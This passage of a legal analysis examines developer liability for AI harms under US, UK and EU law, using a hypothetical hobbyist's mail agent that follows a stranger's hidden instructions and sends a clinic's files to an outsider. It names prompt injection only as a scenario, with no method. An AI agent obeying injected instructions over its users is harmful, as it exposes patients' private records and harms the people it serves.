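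She dismissed the state-law claims too on 2 March 2026, with prejudice, so the investors can't file them again. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* sets out her reasons. Liability for helping a fraud requires actual knowledge of it, and general warnings that scams existed on the exchange didn't prove that the defendants knew about these particular tokens. The defendants also hadn't given substantial assistance by "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist". The consumer-protection claims failed partly because the investors relied on public information and on the defendants' own statements warning of scams.

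Small developers can take some comfort from this, especially if their tools work as intended but other people misuse them. A frank public warning helped the defendants, although it also showed that they knew of the general problem. The case is a weaker guide to the mail agent because the investors alleged fraud, negligent misrepresentation by the issuers and unfair trading, not that the exchange's code lacked a reasonable safeguard. The exchange had also worked as designed, whereas the mail agent sent a clinic's files to a stranger.

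#### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Failla is also the judge in the criminal case against Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash. The service is a mixer, which pools cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders can't tell whose money went where. Prosecutors say that criminals, including North Korean hackers, used it to launder more than $1 billion. After a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm on 6 August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*.

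The government wants to retry Storm on those two charges. Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The DeFi Education Fund, which supports Storm, notes that the existing conviction by itself carries up to five years in prison. The case has no final judgment yet, and no appeal court has reviewed it.

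In a related case, a federal appeals court held in November 2024 that the Treasury had no authority to sanction Tornado Cash's immutable programs, which nobody could alter or own as property, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The article also quotes the fund's warning that Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others misuse. That overstates the danger to a hobbyist. Prosecutors argued that Storm ran a continuing business and knew it was moving criminal money, and a programmer who never learns of a misuse is in a different position. The risk is more realistic for a developer who learns of the misuse, keeps operating the service and earns money from it.

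*Risley* and the Storm case are both largely about what the developers knew. Neither settles what a developer should have known, which the patient's negligence claim depends on.

### Whether software is a product

American judges have disagreed about whether an app is a product. The question matters less while the mail agent is free, since product liability generally applies only to commercial distributors. It would matter if the hobbyist sold subscriptions, and it matters for any claim against the upstream developer.

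Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. Ayanian cites a 1984 California case about the tax on programs delivered on punch cards, which is weak support for a rule about injuries. Sharkey traces the distinction between products and services to judges' wish to spare doctors, accountants and architects from strict liability, because their work depends on human judgement. That reason applies poorly to software that runs without human involvement.

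In 1991, an appeals court in California ruled in a case brought by two people who had become severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, but it accepted that aviation charts could count as products and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated the same way. The remark about software wasn't necessary to the decision, so it didn't bind later judges.

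In recent cases, courts have mostly addressed the question on a motion to dismiss, before anyone has proved anything. At that stage the judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy.

| Case | Alleged harm | Ruling on the product question | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida, May 2025 | Suicide of a 14-year-old who used an AI companion app | A product, as far as the claims concern the app's design | Motion to dismiss; later settled |
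| *Ameer v. Lyft*, Missouri appeals court, 2025 | Killing of a driver by passengers | A ride-hailing app can be a product | Appeal against a dismissal |
| Social-media cases, California state court in Los Angeles, October 2023 | Harm to young users from addictive features | Not a product, but negligence claims may continue | State version of a motion to dismiss |
| Social-media cases, federal court in Oakland, November 2023 | The same | Depends on the feature | Motion to dismiss |

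The two social-media rulings, issued a month apart, concerned the same companies and much the same complaints. The state judge thought product liability was a poor fit for platforms that people experience in different ways. The federal judge asked whether each feature resembled something in a physical product, and declined to classify a platform as a whole. Missing parental controls, for example, can make an app defective much as a missing child-proof cap can make a medicine bottle defective.

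The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction between the chatbot app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and the ideas its characters expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the underlying model technology. This decision is the part of the case most relevant to the mail agent because it suggests how a patient might bring a claim against an upstream developer. But Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with the family, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Ayanian lists three 2025 suits against OpenAI, over two suicides and a murder-suicide, in which the families make similar arguments.

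The mail agent's missing confirmation step would be a design defect even under the feature-by-feature approach, because the complaint is about what the agent did with files, not any idea it expressed. The state judge in Los Angeles might have rejected a product claim, but the patient would have lost little, since the negligence claim would have gone ahead on the same facts.

### Free speech and Section 230

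Developers have two federal defences that makers of physical goods rarely have. The First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

#### Source code as speech

The main free-speech cases challenged export rules that treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code,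 in a case brought by a law professor.

That protection has limits. In 2001 the appeals court for New York heard the case of a magazine that had published a program online that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law regulated what the program did when someone ran it. Failla relied on the same distinction in 2024 when she refused to dismiss the charges against Storm.

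A small developer therefore has a good defence if the government tries to suppress an article containing code, but a poor one if a working program injures somebody. The patient in the mail-agent example objects to the harm caused by running the hobbyist's code, not to anyone reading it.

Character Technologies made a different argument in *Garcia*, that its chatbot's replies were speech its users had a right to receive. The judge said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, and the case settled before she could return to the question.

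#### Information from someone else

Section 230 gives a host such as GitHub a strong argument, since a claim over a repository's contents could treat the host as the publisher of the hobbyist's code. The hobbyist's position is much weaker. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men killed in a speeding car sued Snap over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The federal appeals court for California let the suit continue because the parents were complaining about the company's design, not about anything a user had posted. The mail agent's hidden instructions came from an outsider, but the patient is likewise complaining about a design that let the agent follow them.

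Appeals courts disagree on how far this reasoning goes. In 2024 one held that TikTok's automatic recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect them. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims that social-media recommendations had helped radicalise the gunman who killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The families alleged that the products were defective, but the majority thought they were really trying to hold the companies liable for other people's posts. Both rulings came before any trial.

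Section 230 applies less clearly to generative AI than to recommendations, because the model composes its own output. A German court reached a comparable conclusion under German law in June 2026. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries as an expression of the company's own business. The court rejected Google's arguments that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. A court might also reject a hobbyist's argument that everyone knows agents make mistakes, although the German judges stressed Google's business activities.

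According to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*, San Francisco's city attorney sued operators of websites that make fake nudes, including Richard Tang, who ran a service with the same name as the DeepNude app withdrawn in 2019. Tang, a small AI developer, raised both American defences, Section 230 and free speech. He later settled, so the case produced no ruling on whether either defence protects someone like him.

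### The UK taskforce's statement on English law

English courts have also decided very few cases about harm from AI. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its view of how they would decide such cases (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, for the taskforce, a government-backed panel chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement doesn't bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

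The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concludes that ordinary negligence law can deal with AI where no contract settles the matter. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce's view is that developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed when others use those models in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. A hobbyist who builds a small AI tool is in the position that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the "squeezed middle", where an application developer may be liable to users without being able to recover the cost from the model's maker.

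Two of the taskforce's principles support different conclusions on the mail-agent facts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But the taskforce thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. A prompt injection involves both an autonomous act and misuse. The hobbyist could have prevented it with the confirmation step, so the second principle offers limited protection.

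The taskforce compares developers whose general-purpose AI models are misused with knife makers, who know that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused model could do far more damage than a knife. The firm also cites a 2021 ruling on whether a shipbroker owed a duty to workers in Bangladesh after selling a ship that was likely to be broken up there in dangerous conditions. As in *Tulip*, the court decided only that the claim was arguable.

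The taskforce also cites *Tulip* for the idea that a developer who has issued updates to fix risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This seems to give developers a reason to publish code and stop maintaining it. A&O Shearman thinks the incentive is weak, since a developer who stops fixing faults makes an injury more likely and may breach a duty that exists anyway. That argument is convincing for a company with customers, but less so for a hobbyist, who gains nothing from staying involved and may believe, rightly or wrongly, that abandoning the project is legally safer.

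The hobbyist is unlikely to be strictly liable in England. The taskforce reads the Consumer Protection Act 1987 as generally covering AI only when it is part of a physical product. However, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing how the Act treats pure software.

The patient may be able to recover from the clinic without first suing the hobbyist. A hospital owes its patients a duty that it can't delegate, so the taskforce thinks a National Health Service trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable care. The trust could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. If the clinic owes the same kind of duty, it could have to compensate the patient and then pursue a hobbyist who has $50,000. If the clinic brought its own claim, it could lose part of its damages for ignoring warnings, but the taskforce notes that this defence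 never removes the developer's liability entirely.

For proof, the taskforce suggests simulations that compare different safeguards, and it thinks courts could draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records. The final version adds that when several parties' breaches contributed to one injury, showing that each contributed materially may be enough. A patient could use that argument against the hobbyist and the upstream developer together if both had been careless.

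### Why small cases leave so little trace

San Francisco's suit shows how a case against small developers can end without a judge explaining the law. In an interview for Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, city attorney David Chiu said that the city had served eight defendants. Two had settled, including a company called Briver, which paid $100,000. The city expected default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more. Eleven of the websites had shut down, at least in California. The city got much of what it wanted, but later defendants have almost no judicial reasoning to rely on.

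A city can sue to stop a practice even when it won't collect much money, but an injured patient's lawyer often works for a share of the winnings, usually about a third. Even if the hobbyist handed over everything they own, a third would be about $16,700, and expert witnesses on medicine and software could easily cost more than that. The lawyer would do better to sue the clinic or the model's maker, both of which probably have insurance. So the shortage of rulings against hobbyists is poor evidence that the law protects them.

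A court might still have to judge the hobbyist's conduct in a case against somebody else. Many American states let a jury assign part of the fault to someone nobody has sued, and in some of them each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury there put 40% of the blame on the hobbyist, the patient would lose 40% of the compensation, so the clinic and the model's maker would both have reason to argue for a higher percentage.

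## European Union law on non-commercial and open-source software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts software, including AI, as a product. American judges still decide that question case by case. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction moved forward by one day. Manufacturers are liable without proof of carelessness, but the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A small developer in Europe may therefore face much stricter rules than an American one, or escape product liability altogether, depending on whether the project counts as commercial.

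### Who can claim, and for what

The directive replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud. Lawmakers explained their intentions in recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide courts but don't create rules by themselves. The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the law's final draft, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. They also state that information, such as "the mere source code of software", is not a product.

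People, but not companies, can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. Property counts unless its owner uses it only for work, but any professional use of data rules out a claim for it. Financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

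Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the defendant must hand over relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

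The most important provision for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely for the court to presume it. Claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this provision, which partly answers Weil's worry that nobody can trace causes through a model's inner workings. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

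### How far member states have got

A directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own legislation. The deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

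Germany's parliament passed the new product liability act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The act keeps the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, Austria had not put a government bill before its parliament. An injured person there may have to wait to rely on the new rules, because a directive generally does not let anyone sue a private party until the state has passed a law implementing it.

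The national acts should be nearly identical, since the directive bars states from being stricter or more lenient except where it gives them a choice. For example, states can choose whether to allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence for software, but Finland has long refused it. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties", which might make the easier standard of proof available more often. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

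### Where commercial activity begins

The exclusion covers only open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share, and only when it is supplied non-commercially. A hobbyist's free but closed-source app is therefore not covered. Its author would probably escape liability anyway, because a product counts as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

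Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity. The directive expressly covers products that businesses supply free of charge, and its recitals give the example of a sponsoring campaign. Januschewsky, an Austrian sole trader who builds software, doubts that the exclusion would protect a free tool on a company's website. Januschewsky's blog has little legal authority, but this reading fits the directive's wording.

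| Arrangement | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Code in a public repository, with no income | Outside |
| Sale or subscription | Inside |
| Free use in exchange for personal data, for example for advertising | Inside |
| Personal data used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability | This use alone doesn't bring the software inside |
| Supply by a non-profit organisation | Outside in principle, unless the supply is commercial |
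| Free tool that promotes a company's other business | Probably inside |
| Donations | Not addressed |
| Paid support | Not addressed |

The best guidance on donations and paid support comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. Under its recitals, support is commercial if the developer charges more than it costs to provide. Donations are commercial if they exceed the cost of designing, developing and providing the software, but not if the developer accepts them without intending to make a profit. Courts could apply these tests to product liability but are not obliged to. If they did, a donation button on the mail agent's page would not alone make its programmer a manufacturer, but living on support contracts would.

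A company that builds a free component into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that component. The component's author isn't, because they never placed it on the market. This resembles the outcome that Choi criticises in arguing against open-source exceptions, but it has a practical advantage over leaving the loss with the victim, because the company chose the component, could have tested it, and earns money that it can use to pay compensation. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. Januschewsky concludes that a business that adapts an open-source project and passes it to customers should expect to be treated as one.

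A small firm that sells a software component is less protected. An injured person can sue both that firm and the manufacturer that used the component, and can collect the whole sum from either. If the manufacturer pays, it can normally try to recover the money from the firm. Article 12 removes this right only if the firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the manufacturer agreed by contract to waive the right. Under the EU's general definition, small enterprises have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. A small firm therefore has to negotiate the waiver, often with a much larger customer, and the waiver never limits what the injured person can claim from the firm.

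### The mail agent as a free tool and as a paid one

Suppose the clinic is in Germany and the hobbyist publishes the agent after 8 December 2026. The agent falls outside the directive because it is free, is in a public repository and brings the hobbyist no income. Neither the patient nor the clinic can use these rules against the hobbyist, however unsafe the agent was.

The patient might still have a claim against the upstream developer, which sells access to its model and so acts commercially. According to the recitals, an injured person should be able to sue the maker of a component that is a product in its own right, even if the maker had no part in integrating it. The patient would have to show that the model itself was defective, which the company would dispute on the same grounds as in America. No court has yet ruled on such a claim under the new directive.

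Suppose the hobbyist offers a hosted version for $5 a month, and the clinic is one of 200 subscribers, who together pay $12,000 a year. The hobbyist is now a manufacturer, and the patient no longer has to prove carelessness. An inbox tidier that sends medical files to an outsider plainly lacks the safety the public expects, and a court might call the disclosure an obvious malfunction. It may be enough for the patient to show that the agent followed a stranger's instructions and that this led to the injury, whereas in a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the confirmation step would probably have prevented the loss.

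The second link is harder to prove. A missed treatment is hardly a typical result of defective mail software, so the court may not presume that the deletion caused the injury. The patient would need the clinic's records to show how the appointment was lost.

Most of the defences described in earlier sections fail against the patient. The as-is disclaimer has no effect. A warning not to use the agent for medical records might influence what the public expects of it, but under the recitals a warning can't cure an otherwise defective product. The sender's crime doesn't reduce the hobbyist's liability, since the recitals give an attacker exploiting a security weakness as their example of a third party whose acts don't reduce it. The clinic's carelessness doesn't reduce it either, because only the injured person's fault counts. In some American states, by contrast, the hobbyist would pay only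 a share of the damages.

Abandoning a project would do little to reduce a paid developer's liability under the directive. Manufacturers don't have to issue updates, but they stay liable for a defect caused by a missing security update as long as they are able to supply one. This gives paid developers a reason to keep maintaining their projects, whereas the UK taskforce's suggestion that issuing updates may create a duty of care seemed to give developers a reason to abandon them.

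The clinic can't recover anything under these rules, because it isn't a natural person and its files are professional data. The other patients whose records leaked can't claim for the leak alone, although data-protection law may give them a claim, most obviously against the clinic. If $7 million of the $10 million is the clinic's lost income, as assumed earlier, the hobbyist could owe at most $3 million under the directive, which is still 60 times what the hobbyist owns. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but don't have to.

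The hardest case lies between these two, when a developer gives away the code but charges for a hosted version, as many small developers do. If the clinic had installed the free copy, the hobbyist would argue that it was a separate, non-commercial release, and the patient would argue that it was advertising for the subscription. The patient could rely on the directive's words "free of charge". The hobbyist could rely on the recital protecting public repositories only if the upload wasn't part of a commercial activity. A developer who wants to stay outside the directive would be wise to keep the free and paid projects clearly apart, or not to charge at all.

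### The Cyber Resilience Act

Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, though the Act itself doesn't compensate anyone. Its first duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, and send a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The main requirements, including secure default settings, apply from 11 December 2027.

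The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to hobby projects, under much the same test as the Product Liability Directive, or to people who only contribute code to someone else's project. It does cover small commercial manufacturers, but authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline for early warnings about actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.

The act also creates a category, "stewards", for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Prototype Fund, a German programme for open-source developers, describes stewards' duties as a weaker form of manufacturers' duties. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some attacks, but they can't be fined. Only legal entities can be stewards, so the mail agent's author can't be one. The OpenClaw Foundation might be one,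 as long as it doesn't earn money from the software itself. Steinberger worked alone and lost money on the project, so he probably had no duties as a manufacturer or a steward.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, protects open-source developers less completely. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned by the act, or covered by its transparency rules, which among other things require providers to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Sorting mail isn't a high-risk use. But if a company adapted the agent to screen job applications, the new purpose would be high-risk and the company would take on the provider's duties. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain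 regulated products, such as lifts.

Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers who publish a model's weights under an open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or companies that build on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

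Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who trains such a model further becomes its provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hobbyists who adapt a large model on rented hardware will almost never reach that threshold. The mail agent's author trained nothing, so would not take on a provider's duties under this rule.

### Negligence claims and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

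The open-source exclusion removes only product liability. Article 2 of the Product Liability Directive does not affect national claims based on fault, so the patient could still sue the free mail agent's developer for negligence. The outcome would depend heavily on the country.

Germany's Civil Code requires anyone who carelessly injures another person's body, health or property to pay compensation, with no exemption for amateurs. Lost income by itself isn't on that list, so the clinic would face much the same difficulty as in America. German law also holds the giver of a gift liable only for intent or gross negligence, and German lawyers often treat open-source licences as gifts. In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice applied this milder standard to a farmer's tort claim over free potato pulp that had made his cattle ill. The clinic might therefore have to prove at least gross negligence,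 while the patient, who accepted no gift from the hobbyist, should need to prove only ordinary negligence. France's general rule on fault also covers purely financial loss, so the clinic would have a better chance there.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output led to the damage. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only when the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

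The presumption would have made little difference to the patient's claim against the hobbyist. The mail agent isn't high-risk, and an expert can test a copy with and without the confirmation step, so a court might well have found that the causal link was not excessively difficult to prove. Even with the presumption, the patient would have had to prove that the deleted file led to the injury. The presumption would have helped more against the upstream developer, where the dispute would be about what better safety training could have achieved.

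The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. Axel Voss, the German MEP who had led work on it, objected that this would leave a "Wild West" that would benefit large technology companies. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted an opinion for Parliament's internal market committee, had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The concern about timing was reasonable, since neither the AI Act nor the new product rules had yet been tested in court. But the product rules can't fully replace the proposal, because they don't cover non-commercial software or compensate businesses.

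In a July 2025 study for Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued for going further than the abandoned proposal. He doubted that making fault easier to prove would achieve much and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator answerable to the victim. Victims would then not have to work out who in the chain was to blame, but the patient would gain nothing because a mail-tidying tool isn't high-risk.

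## United States laws and bills on AI liability

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the EU's Product Liability Directive. As of August 2026, the only bill in the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected AI bills that had become law was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. It applies to the people who post the images and the sites that show them, so writing an app like DeepNude isn't in itself an offence under the act.

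Congress seems not to have passed a law on AI liability as of early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though sponsors often reintroduce them. Some states have moved faster, and two California laws already apply. The table compares the California laws with three federal proposals.

| Measure and status | Whom it covers | What the other side must prove | Effect of small size or no commercial aim | Later modification | Disclaimers |
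|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316, California (in force since January 2026) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Every ordinary element of the claim | None | Whoever modifies the AI loses the same defence | Unaffected |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A breach of the act, in a suit by the state attorney general | Leaves small developers out | Covers only those who use that much computing power themselves | Irrelevant |
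| AI LEAD Act, US Senate (introduced September 2025) | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies AI | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | None | Narrow defence for harm due solely to unauthorised changes | Unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability |
| Trump America AI Act, US Senate (discussion draft, March 2026) | AI developers and some deployers | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | No exemption reported | A deployer who substantially modifies the product counts as a developer | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act |
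| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate (announced October 2026) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | For developers, missing safeguards and actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack | No exemption reported | No rule reported | No effect on prosecutors |

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies equally to the hobbyist, the model's maker, the clinic, and a stranger who copies and alters the hobbyist's code. It has no exemption for small developers, free tools or open-source code.

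Nobody is known to have won a case by arguing that an AI system was itself responsible for the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes only one attempt, which took place in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral at full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars.

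TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of AB 316 but feared that courts would read an early version as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to foreseeability or someone else's fault. The state Senate amended the bill to address this objection. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

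Under the final text, claimants must still prove every element of negligence or product liability, so TechNet's continued warnings of strict liability are unconvincing. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a supporter, admitted that the bill did nothing to make claimants' cases easier to prove.

The legislature's example is a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars and skips some recommended tests. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The company can't defend itself by saying that the software accelerated the car on its own, but the pedestrian still has to show that the testing was inadequate and that this led to the crash.

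Under AB 316, the hobbyist in the mail-agent example couldn't argue in defence that the agent forwarded the clinic's files autonomously. The hobbyist could still argue that no reasonable builder would expect a mail tidier to injure a patient, citing the model's unpredictability as evidence. A competent lawyer will often be able to turn the first argument into the second. AB 316 changes little for a hobbyist who left out an obvious safeguard, because blaming the agent was never a promising defence. It also stops the clinic from blaming the agent if the patient sues the clinic.

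In California, evidence of other people's fault helps a defendant less than the legislature's example implies. Under a 1986 ballot measure, each defendant pays only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering. But a claimant can collect all the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, from any defendant who was at fault.

Suppose the patient's loss is $3 million, of which $2 million is economic, and a jury puts 40% of the fault on the hobbyist and 60% on the clinic. The patient can collect the full $2 million of economic losses from the clinic, plus 60% of the other $1 million, for a total of $2.6 million. If the hobbyist can't pay, the patient is left at most $400,000 short. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share of all losses, the shortfall could be as much as $1.2 million.

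### Frontier-safety laws and SB 1047

California's main AI safety statute, SB 53, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Training at that scale costs many millions of dollars, so the statute does not cover hobbyists. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the act gives injured people no compensation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds.

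These laws might still help the patient indirectly. If the model's maker had published a plan for testing its models and then ignored it, the patient's lawyer could offer that as evidence of carelessness. The lawyer could not use this argument against the hobbyist, who has no such plan.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Its first versions required developers to be able to shut down their models, and open-source developers objected because they can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. In the summer of 2024, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. He also amended the bill so that someone who trained a covered model further would take on a developer's duties only after spending more than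 $10 million on it. Below that amount, the original company would remain responsible.

These were gains for people who build on other people's models, though Andrew Ng and many other supporters of open source still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same limitation.

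Thresholds based on training cost make sense for the disasters these laws were written to prevent, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. They do not reliably predict harm on the scale of the clinic's, because the mail agent's author did not train a model and the damage came from giving an existing one access to a mailbox.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. They were concerned about chatbots harming children, as in *Garcia*. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. The bill reaches far beyond the large technology companies that both senators spoke of holding to account.

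The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for "personal or commercial use" or for use by someone else. The bill has no exemption for small size, low revenue, free release or open-source licences. Its definition of an AI system includes any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to facilitate decisions, whether or not it learns from data. On a literal reading, that covers a spam filter and perhaps a spreadsheet. The hobbyist would plainly be a developer, as would millions of people who don't think of their programs as AI.

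#### Grounds for a claim

A claimant could win on any of four grounds. The first three are that the developer designed the product carelessly, failed to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings, or made a specific promise about the product that turned out to be false. The fourth is strict liability for a product that was unreasonably dangerous in any reasonably foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took "all possible care". Strict liability depends on the product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", so it also covers tools that are given away.

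To claim careless design, the patient would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as the confirmation step. The bill does not expressly require this for a strict liability claim, so a patient who couldn't identify a safer design might rely on strict liability instead. A court might still apply the requirement when deciding what "unreasonably dangerous" means.

The bill still requires the defect or carelessness to be a proximate cause of the harm, so the hobbyist could dispute whether the patient's injury was foreseeable. For this small developer, the bill matters most because it covers more kinds of harm, overrides the licence, and makes the clinic answer for the hobbyist.

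#### Financial losses and distress

Harm under the bill includes financial and reputational injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle. Harm also includes some emotional distress. The other patients, whose files the agent sent to a stranger, would have a better chance of compensation than under ordinary negligence law.

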